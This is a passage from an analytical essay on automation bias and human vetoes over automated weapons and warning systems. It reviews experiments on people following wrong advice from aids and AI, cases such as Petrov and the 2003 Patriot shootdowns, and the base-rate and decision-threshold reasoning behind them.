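In a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, Skitka tested several ways of reducing these errors. Some students received the usual instructions, which said they could check the aid. Others learned they must check it, and a third group also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid.

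Only the lesson about the errors clearly helped. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, about a third fewer than the 3.84 under the usual training. The lesson did not reduce the number of events they missed. Neither the word "Verify" nor a second person made a difference. The co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to work through, which probably left little attention for the gauges. People also tend to make less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites an earlier study in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

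Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. This was true of both experts and novices, and simple practice did not fix it. They also concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias, and that it affected teams as well as individuals. This is compatible with Skitka's result, since the lesson reduced errors of commission but came nowhere near eliminating them.

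### Long watches, rare targets and false alarms

A person supervising a reliable system spends most of the time watching it work correctly. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines towards the end of a watch. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps for two hours, without distractions, and report the occasional double step. The double steps were easy for a fresh observer to see. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth reported that people missed about 15 percent of them in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

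People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, even when they haven't been watching for long. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. Those who rarely found anything gave up the search sooner. An air-defence operator looking for the system's occasional wrong label has a similar problem, which gets harder as the system improves and its mistakes become rarer. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

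Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore real ones. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton interrupted students' work with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were genuine. About nine in ten students matched their response rate roughly to the percentage of genuine alarms. This is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell the alarms apart, because if 75 percent are genuine and a person answers 75 percent at random, they ignore about a quarter of the real ones.

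Automation can therefore bias people in either direction. They become more likely to accept the mistakes of a system that is nearly always right, and to ignore correct warnings from one that often raises false alarms. In 2003, the day after it had shot down a friendly jet, the Patriot battery ignored 15 missiles shown on its display. It was probably right to do so, but the students' behaviour suggests that it might also have ignored real missiles.

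### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The experiments closest to air defence asked people to identify aircraft. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. Participants learned to distinguish their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They then classified ten partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds for each. After most of their answers, an adviser recommended "friendly" or "enemy", and they could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether it was right.

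People changed 23 percent of their answers. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI (knowledge, familiarity and experience combined) changed an estimated 20 percent. The estimate was 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know little about AI distrust it, people who know a bit more trust it too much, and people who know a lot use it more sensibly.

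The curve alone doesn't establish this, because it counts changes to a right answer together with changes to a wrong one. People with a strong AI background might have been more stubborn. Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly in practice. Among them, the share of answer changes that were improvements rose with AI background, from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

The task was also very hard for most people. With no time limit and nothing hidden, they correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of five practice aircraft. That is barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser.

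Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When AI advice was wrong on the easier aircraft, the cadets adopted it an estimated 8 percent of the time and the civilians 18 percent. (The paper's headline figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, are lower because they also count trials in which the advice was right.)

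The cadets paid more attention than the young civilians to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed 8.5 percent of their answers when it had been tested extensively and 4.6 percent when testing was still under way, while the civilians' rates barely differed. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education, including lessons about AI, made the cadets more careful. The cadets also identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. The estimates adjust for practice scores, but five aircraft give only a rough measure of skill, so ability may still explain part of the difference in how the two groups responded to the adviser.

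The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and concludes that people were much more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. The 45 percent figure looks too high. It supposedly covers only trials in which the AI disagreed with the person's first answer. But 236 cadets each classified five easier aircraft, and four of the nine experimental conditions used an AI adviser, so there were only about 524 AI-advised trials with those aircraft. The paper counts 516, so it seems to have included trials in which the AI and the cadet already agreed. Many cadets counted as rejecting correct advice may simply have kept a correct answer.

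### When a chatbot is wrong

People using current AI systems often accept wrong answers even when free to ignore them. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people puzzles with a tempting but wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first of three experiments, people scored 25 percentage points higher than an unaided group when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Across all three, they accepted its faulty reasoning 73 percent of the time and overruled it 20 percent, according to Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking*. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after it had misled them.

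Professional knowledge gives only partial protection. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, describes a trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six fictional patients after completing a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70 percent did. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. The newsletter AI-Rx gives average diagnostic scores of 84.9 percent for the first group and 73.3 percent for the second. The second group still scored fairly well, but only half its cases contained errors, so its average probably understates the harm in those cases.

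In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants started with high trust in an AI assistant and lost it only when they found out about its mistakes. They discussed science, logic and probability questions with the assistant for up to five minutes each. For some participants, it had argued for the wrong answer every time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, this unreliable assistant persuaded them 21 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for one that had always been right. Without that feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded them 48 percent of the time, no less often than the reliable one.

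Some missile crews get more of this kind of feedback than others. Petrov had worked on his satellite system for years and had seen it fail. The Patriot crews who saw false missiles before the 2003 invasion learned about some of the system's errors, but units in different countries did not share what they had seen. Someone who sees a particular fault for the first time is in roughly the same position as the participants in Jones and colleagues' study who never learned the answers.

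### Explanations, stated confidence and deciding first

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues found that people corrected an AI's wrong advice only about four times in ten, whether or not the AI explained it. The 240 participants judged used-car prices with advice that the AI based on photographs and written specifications, and that was right 75 percent of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from about 70 to 75 percent.

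Explanations did little to help clinicians either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which a systematically biased AI reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7 percent. Adding explanations brought it to 63.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Longer explanations may even do harm. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on AI and self-assessment, cites experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which more elaborate explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling which were right.

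Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. These participants followed the advice more often when the two conclusions agreed, although the experimenters had made the AI equally accurate either way. Disagreement did not change their decisions. Trusting agreement was understandable, since it is often useful evidence in real life. But operators made a similar mistake in April 2003, when they became more confident about the false missile because several Patriot batteries reported it.

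A system can also state how certain it is. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI expressed high certainty and 5.6 when it expressed low certainty. This difference is useful only if the system is more accurate when it expresses more certainty. The Soviet satellite computer gave its false warning the highest reliability rating, and Petrov needed some knowledge of the software to find that suspicious.

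Deciding before seeing the advice might protect people from being led by it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested both orders with 70 clinicians. Those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85 percent, compared with 82 percent for those who gave their own first, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-first group did about 9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

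This is weak evidence against deciding first, because the AI scored about 90 percent on its own. Following it was usually right, so the trial mainly tested whether clinicians would accept good advice. The AI also seems to have copied clinicians when it gave a second opinion, so its agreement did little to confirm their diagnoses. When it received the clinician's answer before giving its own, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 percent of a sample of cases, compared with 3 percent when it went first.

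Everyone in the two aircraft experiments decided before receiving advice, which may partly explain why the cadets and civilians resisted wrong advice better than Skitka's students. Neither experiment can test this explanation, because neither had a group that saw the advice first. Mishra and colleagues report more promising results from "cognitive forcing", a family of methods that reduce over-reliance but make accepting advice more work. They also cite research suggesting that being able to verify a claim for oneself matters more than getting an explanation.

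### From volunteers to missile crews

| Experiment | Participants | Wrong advice followed | What they could check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, first study | Students with an aid | 65% | Gauges and a map that were always right |
| Skitka, second study | Students, alone or in pairs | 54% | The same |
| Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin | West Point cadets | 8% | A partly hidden picture of the aircraft |
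| Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin | Young civilians | 18% | The same |
| Shaw and Nave | Adults using a chatbot | 73% | Their own reasoning |

The percentages are not strictly comparable. In the aircraft experiment, for example, some people had already chosen the same wrong answer as the AI, so they had nothing to change and did not count as following it. Even so, the range of 8 to 73 percent is too wide for a planner to apply any standard rate to a missile crew.

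In one respect, all these participants had an easier job than the crews, because the evidence they needed was on the screen or they could work out the answer themselves. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could not see the aircraft, and its missing IFF reply was not an independent check on the computer's label. The experimenters also warned Skitka's students that the aid made mistakes, whereas the Army had trained its Patriot crews to trust the system.

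Real crews know their equipment far better than volunteers know a game they have just learned. The cadets' results suggest that skill at the task helps, though the cadets were also students and had not operated a weapon under attack. But experience does not reliably prevent automation bias. Skitka reports that a parallel NASA study also found it in pilots working in pairs.

The stakes are harder to reproduce. Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them how they had done, which improved their scores but did not stop the faulty chatbot from misleading them. A small payment is a poor substitute for the fear of dying, which might make a crew check more carefully but also changes which mistake seems worse. The Patriot crew thought a missile was coming straight at them, so wrongly refusing to fire could have killed them. Petrov was more afraid of helping to start a war.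 The same amount of fear could therefore lead one person to accept a warning and another to reject it.

Time pressure doesn't have a simple effect either. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, the evidence is mixed on whether people rely more on a machine when hurried, as many researchers expect, and the effect may depend on the task. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, a time limit lowered people's scores, a correct chatbot made up some of the loss, and a faulty one lowered scores with or without the limit. The cadets in the aircraft experiments had only a few seconds, less than the Tornado crew's minute, but they had a picture to examine and rarely adopted wrong advice. Extra minutes would have helped the Tornado crew mainly because the aircraft's path would have stopped matching the computer's label.

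None of the experiments reproduced Patriot's automatic mode, in which the system fires unless the crew stops it. In Skitka's experiment, students who did nothing when the aid gave a wrong instruction avoided the error, and in the aircraft test, people who did nothing kept their first answer. A crew in automatic mode would have to notice the mistake without being asked for approval and stop the shot in time, so it could fail through inattention as well as misplaced trust.

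## How much can so few cases prove?

The experiments found no standard rate at which people catch a machine's mistakes, and the real cases can't provide one either. In the famous examples, people seem to overrule the machine well in nuclear alarms and badly in air defence, but differences in how the two kinds of case become public could account for much of the contrast.

### Which cases leave a record

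A nuclear false alarm that someone catches can become a well-known story decades later. If a veto had failed and led to full-scale nuclear war, the war would have destroyed most of the archives and killed many of the people who might have studied them. Anyone reading about nuclear false alarms today therefore lives in a world where none led to such a war, whether the odds of escaping one were good or poor.

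In air defence, failures are the best documented cases, because friendly-fire deaths always prompt an investigation and correct refusals to fire seldom do. The public knows about the two Patriot batteries that reportedly refused to shoot in April 2003 only because unnamed Army sources talked to a journalist.

Secrecy hides other cases. In the Chatham House study *Too Close for Comfort*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) list 13 incidents of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002, and warn that these may be a small fraction of the total. They found no reported incident in China and know even less about North Korea, but do not treat the lack of reports as evidence of safety. Britain and the United States attract more scrutiny than other nuclear states partly because they release more information.

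The list also contains little evidence about machines. Only the alarms of November 1979, June 1980 and September 1983 began with false data from warning equipment. Most of the other entries are political crises or misunderstandings, such as the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil.

### Why there is no success rate

Estimating how often people catch a machine's errors requires knowing how many errors they had a chance to catch. Petrov caught one and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not, but writers chose both cases because of how they ended, so a success rate of one in two would reflect that choice. It would also combine the decisions of an officer reporting to other command centres and a crew who thought a missile was about to hit them.

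American Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, but we can't tell what share of the system's mistakes they caught without knowing how many it made. They would have caught half if the system had mislabelled only four aircraft, and 99 percent if it had produced 200 false missile tracks. Riggs's sources spoke of hundreds of false tracks, but many of those appeared before the invasion, and some may never have seemed worth shooting at.

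The American nuclear records from January 1979 to June 1980 come closest to a full count. Four alarms in that period led to threat assessment conferences, and officers correctly rejected all four. Four cases are still too few to establish much, because officers who decided by tossing a coin would have got them all right one time in 16.

### A warning on an ordinary night

Real nuclear attacks are so rare that most warnings will be false even if the equipment is good. Suppose an attack comes on one night in 100,000, the system gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000, and it detects 99 percent of attacks. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

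In ten million nights there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1 percent of its warnings (99 of roughly 10,100) would be real.

An officer who answered "false alarm" to every warning, without looking at the screen, would be right about 99 percent of the time. On 26 September 1983, this officer would have given the same answer as Petrov. The two would differ only in a real attack, which this officer would certainly miss.

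Psychologists use signal detection theory to distinguish between a person's ability to tell real signals from false ones and their general readiness to say yes. Measuring either requires results from both real attacks and false alarms, and no nuclear duty officer has ever faced a real attack. One correct refusal therefore does not show that an officer can tell the two apart. Petrov's reasons for refusing are better evidence of that ability than the outcome, although they come from interviews he gave years later.

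The result depends heavily on how common real attacks are, which is called the base rate. If a crisis made an attack 100 times more likely, so that one came every 1,000 nights, a warning would have about a 50 percent chance of being real. Petrov gave the same odds, but with the example's false-alarm rate, he would have had to expect an attack about once every three years, which seems high even for 1983. He might have thought instead that false alarms with the top reliability rating were much rarer than one night in 1,000.

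### The same calculation for Patriot

The Defense Science Board's figures allow a similar calculation for Iraq in 2003, when coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If Patriot had misclassified one flight in 10,000, it would have produced 4.1 false tracks. If all of these had looked like ballistic missiles, adding the nine real missiles would have made 13.1 warnings, of which about 69 percent would have been real.

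Anti-radiation missiles were a much smaller threat, because aircraft usually launch them and Iraq was not flying any. If we assume a one-in-ten chance of a single launch, crews could expect 0.1 Iraqi anti-radiation missiles. If the 4.1 false tracks had all been given that label instead, about 2 percent of warnings (0.1 out of 4.2) would have been real.

With the same error rate, then, the Patriot crew that shot down the Hornet would have had good reason to believe its label, while the crew that shot down the Tornado would have had very little.

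The 69 percent figure is fragile, however. With 200 false ballistic tracks instead of 4.1, it would fall to about 4 percent.

### How sure should a crew be before firing?

Even an unlikely threat can justify firing if missing it would be much worse than shooting by mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *F* the harm from a wrong shot and *M* the harm from a miss.

Firing is a mistake only if the threat is false, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Holding fire is a mistake only if the threat is real, so its expected cost is *pM*. Firing is the better choice when

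(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*.

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *F* < *p*(*F* + *M*), so a crew should fire when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

The threshold is 50 percent if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 1 percent if a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrong shot.

Bertuccelli's *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (2004), a student presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated that missing a missile could kill thousands of people and a wrong shot fewer than ten. For a ballistic missile, the table assumes 1,000 deaths from a miss and ten from a wrong shot. For an anti-radiation missile, it assumes that a miss would kill five soldiers and a wrong shot two airmen.

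| Warning | Chance that it is real | Wrong shot or confirmation (*F*) | Miss (*M*) | Threshold | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile, Iraq | 69% | 10 deaths | 1,000 deaths | 1% | Fire |
| Anti-radiation missile, Iraq | 2% | 2 deaths | 5 deaths | 29% | Hold fire |
| Nuclear attack, ordinary night | 1% | At least as bad as a miss | No figure assumed | 50% or more | Refuse |

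On these figures, firing at an apparent ballistic missile was a sensible policy, even though it led to Nathan White's death. It would remain sensible if only 4 percent of the warnings were real. The Tornado shot is much harder to defend. Losing a radar could expose the troops behind it to other missiles, so failing to fire at a real missile might have led to far more than five deaths. But it would have had to lead to more than 82 to justify the shot.

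Bertuccelli was puzzled that Patriot crews seemed to keep trusting the system after seeing false tracks, and suspected that signal detection theory left out the pressure of battle. He also wondered whether the loss of aircrew was not comparable to the loss of thousands of civilians. The rule supports the second explanation, because with the values in the table, crews should keep firing at apparent ballistic missiles until false tracks outnumber real ones by 100 to one.

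For Petrov, *F* was the harm from confirming a false attack, which might have helped start a nuclear war. *M* was the harm from dismissing a real one, which would have deprived Soviet leaders of some warning time but probably not of their ability to retaliate. *F* was therefore probably larger than *M*, which would put the threshold above 50 percent and make refusal the better choice at even odds. Other command centres would have checked his report, which reduces the expected harm from either mistake. If the checks reduce both in the same proportion, the threshold stays the same.

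The rule compares firing now with not firing at all, and leaves out waiting for more information, which probably would have saved the Tornado. It also assumes that the crew can estimate the probability and the harms, which is hard to do in a minute and harder when the crew's own lives are part of *M*.

### Threats that people dismissed

Refusing to believe a warning has also killed people. At 7:02 a.m. on 7 December 1941, two Army privates at the Opana radar station in Hawaii detected a very large group of aircraft more than 130 miles to the north. They telephoned the information centre, where Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot with little training for the job, was on his second shift. Tyler knew that American B-17 bombers were due from California and told the privates not to worry. The aircraft were the first wave of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, which began less than an hour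 later and killed about 2,400 Americans.

Like Petrov, Tyler used independent knowledge of what was likely to be in the sky to explain an alarming signal. The B-17s were real and were approaching from roughly the same direction. But by most accounts, the privates did not tell him they had detected more than 50 aircraft, far too many to be the dozen bombers he was expecting.

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the jet and asked it by radio to identify itself. But Iraq was at war with Iran and on fairly good terms with the United States, and Iraqi pilots often flew past American ships on their way to Iranian targets. Stark had an automatic gun for shooting down missiles at close range, but the crew had left it on standby. In 2003, Patriot crews put their launchers on standby to avoid shooting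 down friendly aircraft.

The deaths of 37 sailors on Stark give a rough value of *M* for USS Vincennes. If Captain Rogers had weighed that many deaths among his crew against the deaths of the 290 people on the airliner, he should have fired only if he was at least 89 percent sure of an attack. If he had expected an attack to kill 290 of his crew, the threshold would have been 50 percent. Rogers didn't know how many people were on the aircraft, but an officer had told him that it might be commercial.

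A drone killed three American soldiers and wounded more than 70 people at Tower 22, a small base in Jordan, on 28 January 2024. Ammon News' *Report reveals failures behind attack on U.S. base in Jordan* (2025), which reproduces a Washington Post account of the Army's investigation, says the radar display showed an unknown object approaching from the south about four minutes before the explosion, but nobody pursued the warning. The watch team was concentrating on an American drone coming in to land. Its members told investigators they had seen only two objects, which they judged to be birds or too far away to matter.

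About 90 minutes earlier, an intelligence report had warned that militias were openly discussing an attack. The second-in-command told the team to "stay vigilant", but the night crew was tired and led by an enlisted soldier instead of an officer. Investigators found that its members did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions. The crew's mistake was to leave an ambiguous contact unexamined. They had no explicit alarm to reject, because the radar did not classify objects as drones.

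Tower 22 had electronic equipment for jamming drones but no weapon to shoot them down. The most useful response was to order everyone to take cover. If the contact had been harmless, most of the base's 350 troops would have lost some sleep. If failing to warn of a real attack was 1,000 times as bad as a needless night in the bunkers, the order was worth giving even when the probability of an attack was only 0.1 percent. Frequent false alarms would raise that threshold, because people would start to ignore the order.

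These cases are also a selected group, because people learned of each mistake through the deaths it caused. If a crew had dismissed an attacker that then turned back, they might never have discovered their error.

### Luck or restraint?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky, and that individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol. Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist who co-wrote their study, argues that officials and scholars are overconfident about their ability to control nuclear crises, partly because they have failed to learn from past ones (*The unbearable lightness of luck*, 2017). According to Weiner (2023), the usual histories suggest that nuclear deterrence "fails safe" because cooler heads prevail and safeguards work. Pelopidas argues that some of the escapes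 from disaster were coincidences.

Bruno Tertrais, a French strategic analyst, rejects the view that luck has prevented nuclear use. In *“On the brink”—really?* (2017), he examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents, and found that the people in charge had been careful in nearly all of them. He judged that none had come very close to nuclear use. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, makes a similar case against nuclear alarmism, noting that nobody has used the bomb since 1945 although eight more states have built it and many crises have involved nuclear powers. *A Limit to Safety* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains the reasoning behind this view, which is that states with nuclear weapons take every necessary precaution because the consequences are so terrible.

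Eighty-one years without nuclear use are only weak evidence that the annual risk is low. If the risk had been 1 percent a year throughout, the chance of going that long without nuclear use would have been 44 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it would have been 92 percent. The record is only about twice as likely under the lower risk, so it doesn't help much in deciding between the two estimates. Scouras, an analyst at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, considers historical cases an essential foundation for estimating the risk, but thinks no single method is enough.

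Very low risks are even harder to confirm from experience. Lewis and colleagues describe a 1955 US Army report that treated a 1-in-100,000 annual chance of a hydrogen bomb accidentally detonating in the United States as acceptable. It would take about 300,000 years without an accident to establish with 95 percent confidence that the risk was that low.

The record is better at ruling out the most extreme claims about luck. If each of the 13 incidents on Lewis and colleagues' list had independently carried a 50 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance that none would lead to it would have been one in 8,192. At 10 percent each, it would have been about one in four. Most of the incidents therefore probably carried less than a 50 percent chance of nuclear use, but several could have been very dangerous.

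Historians might well have survived to record a nuclear torpedo fired near Cuba or a single nuclear bomb used at Kargil, so the absence of such events is some evidence that they were unlikely. This reasoning doesn't extend to a war that would have left nobody to study it, because survivors would find no such war in the record whatever the odds were.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether people, like sensors, make mistakes independently. If four command posts each had a one-in-ten chance of accepting a false warning, the chance that all four would accept it would be one in 10,000 if their mistakes were unrelated, but a shared fear of attack could raise it to nearly one in ten. Tertrais's position is strongest where the checks were separate, as in the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, while Pelopidas's is stronger where everyone might have been wrong for the same reason.

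Supporters of the luck argument sometimes exaggerate individual cases. Lewis and colleagues write that Petrov's decision prevented anyone from authorising a launch in response to the false warning, but this ignores the higher command centres that would probably have caught the error. Chatham House's later case study claims that the alarm could very easily have led to nuclear war, but also accepts that Soviet policy was probably to wait until an attack was under way.

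Some histories say that General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba in 1962, had authority to use nuclear weapons if the Americans landed. Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* traces this claim to unsigned instructions that Moscow never sent, and concludes that he probably had no such authority.

Pelopidas's side can fairly reply that safeguards can fail in ways nobody has foreseen. Lewis and colleagues cite the sociologist John Downer, who uses the term "epistemic accident" for a failure caused by an engineering assumption that seemed reasonable until it proved wrong. Oko's false alarm is a good example, because sunlight triggered it despite a viewing angle that normally kept sunlight out. Past successes therefore give little evidence of whether safeguards will hold when another assumption proves wrong.

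The two sides also use "luck" in different senses. Armed Forces Journal's *Luck in war* distinguishes luck in how an action turns out, luck in the circumstances a person faces, and luck in the traits a person has. Petrov may have reasoned carefully and still have been on duty by luck, if he was covering for a sick colleague. So Tertrais and Pelopidas can both be right, Tertrais that people behaved prudently and Pelopidas that nobody had ensured such people would be in place.

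Arms Control Wonk (2019) offers another explanation, that Petrov and Arkhipov had a sense of human connectedness. This may have motivated them, but it is hard to test. The crews who shot down friendly aircraft presumably valued human life too, and thought they were protecting it.

Leaders may also have learned from close calls. Kalanyos argues in *What Luck Has to Do With It* that the scares of the early 1980s changed American and Soviet leaders' attitudes to nuclear security. If so, the risk has not been constant since 1945, and earlier escapes may have made later ones more likely.

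For false alarms from warning systems, the evidence favours Tertrais. The best-documented alarms ended well short of a launch decision, and officers usually had several separate ways to discover the error. The Cuban missile crisis is a better case for Pelopidas, because people far down the chain of command could have started the fighting. *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein, 2025) treats malfunctioning military organisations as a possible cause of inadvertent war, and describes how people at many levels of both forces had the power to affect events. *Facing Nuclear War* (Lebow, 2023) examines what would have followed if particular events had gone differently, and finds a higher risk of runaway escalation than scholars generally assume. Such estimates depend on guesses about how people would have reacted, but historical research supports a similar conclusion. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*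 (Morgan, 2023) shows that early histories credited President Kennedy's skill, while later ones gave more weight to miscalculation, last-minute compromise and good luck. Even Gavin, who thinks others exaggerate nuclear dangers, accepts that the crisis posed a real threat of thermonuclear war.

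## What makes a veto more likely to work?

Whether past operators were careful or lucky, armed forces can change the conditions in which the next one decides. They can require a person's approval before the weapon fires, give the crew more time or better evidence, train them on false alarms and protect those who object. Most of these measures also make a crew more likely to let a real attack through.

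### Requiring a yes before firing

A weapon that waits for approval won't fire while its operator is distracted, confused or cut off from headquarters. This protects friendly aircraft from accidents like the loss of the Hornet in 2003, when, by Hawley's account, an officer readied the launchers without meaning to fire. Requiring approval helps much less when the crew believes a mistaken identification on the screen. Kahn and colleagues point out that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved firing at a misidentified track.

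A requirement for approval is also stronger if it is built into the hardware. The Iranian operator who shot down Flight 752 broke a rule that required outside approval, and his battery still fired. Some newer weapons rely partly on procedure to ensure approval. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes Altius drones, made by the American arms company Anduril, as able to carry out a whole mission by themselves. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. If such a requirement depends on operating procedure, a commander can lift it without changing the weapon.

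In Hawley's judgement, the drawback of the Air Force's approval rule was that it effectively removed Patriot from combat in April 2003. He wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force. According to the Army's 2020 manual, commanders commonly delegate the authority to fire at ballistic missiles, so the restrictions may have eased since 2017 or may vary by region.

### The Army's way and the Navy's way

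The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are very similar weapons, but the two services have operated them under different philosophies. According to Kahn and colleagues, both systems can identify tracks automatically or leave identification to the crew, and they have much the same firing modes.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors helped identify a track, and could do so by hand even when the system was in an autonomous mode. Navy training material made the people on watch responsible for the result. Kahn and colleagues call the Army's approach a bias towards the system and the Navy's a bias towards the human.

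Relying on automation and relying on people have both led to fatal errors. Patriot crews accepted wrong labels from a computer, while the crew of USS Vincennes accepted wrong reports from each other. A military service that relies more on people therefore needs a way to check their reports against the instruments.

The comparison can't show which service's approach is safer, because there were very few accidents, they happened 15 years apart, and the crews had different jobs. The Vincennes crew was in a gunfight near a civilian air route, while the Patriot crews were watching for ballistic missiles.

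Kahn and colleagues find a similar contrast in airliners. Airbus software stops pilots from exceeding certain limits, while Boeing traditionally lets the pilot overrule the software. Both companies' aircraft have good safety records. But Boeing added software to the 737 Max without explaining the change well to pilots, and two crashes followed, killing 346 people. Pilots could override the software, but American investigators found that the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed when it rated the hazard. The Army had made a similar untested assumption about Patriot's operators.

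### Buying time and finding other evidence

Extra time is useful if better information will arrive before it runs out. Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it approached, so a rule to fire at the last moment when an interceptor could still work, instead of the first, might have saved the aircraft.

Captain Rogers of the USS Vincennes waited, but his information got worse while he waited because his crew began to report, wrongly, that the aircraft was descending.

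Waiting also uses up the time for a second shot if the first one misses, and a crew that waits while under attack by a real anti-radiation missile risks being killed. Waiting is much less risky for a nuclear power whose forces can survive a first strike, because its leaders do not have to act on a warning at all. Soviet planners chose to wait partly for that reason.

A second source of evidence is useful only if it could have contradicted the first. The Tornado's missing IFF reply gave the crew almost no new evidence, because the computer's label already took it into account. The early-warning aircraft's report on the Hornet was better evidence, but the battery needed a way to match the report to its own track, and the crew needed to see that the two disagreed.

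More data can also make a display harder to use. In 2009, ice on an Air France airliner disrupted its speed readings and the autopilot shut off. According to Kahn and colleagues, the cockpit produced so many alerts that the pilots had great difficulty working out what was happening. They stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic. An air-defence crew with one minute to decide would probably benefit more from a plain notice that two sources conflict than from another screen.

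The crew also needs to know when a source of evidence has stopped working. The Navy's repairs after the Gettysburg shootdown restored evidence that the ship's crew had mistakenly thought they were getting.

### Practising on false alarms

Hawley sets three conditions for the prudent use of highly automated weapons. Users must accept that the system can be wrong and learn from experience when to trust it. They must have expertise built up on difficult cases. Developers must test their designs with operators early enough to change the designs. He judges that the Army met none of these conditions before the 2003 war.

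The Army then accepted that Patriot is not always right and added more oversight of decisions to fire. Trainees began to practise on incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught them how to query the system to check its classification of a track.

But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the courses had not become much longer and the Army still moved soldiers to other jobs before they were fully proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when a test departed from its script. Practice on known false alarms evidently did not prepare crews well for unfamiliar ones. This fits Skitka's experiment, in which a lesson about automation errors led students to follow only about a third fewer wrong instructions.

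Instructors could mix false tracks into ordinary drills without telling the crew which ones were false. Operators would then see the system's mistakes more often than they do in service, where errors are easy to miss because they are rare. The drills would have to run on separate equipment to avoid a repeat of NORAD's November 1979 false alarm. They would also need realistic faults, which Raytheon's trainer could not produce before the 2003 invasion.

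Crews can also learn to distrust automation too much. Hawley warns that they may then restrict it when its freedom to act matters most. Drills should therefore include real attacks that look odd, and instructors should count the attacks a crew fails to engage as well as its wrong shots, to show whether it can tell real attacks from false ones.

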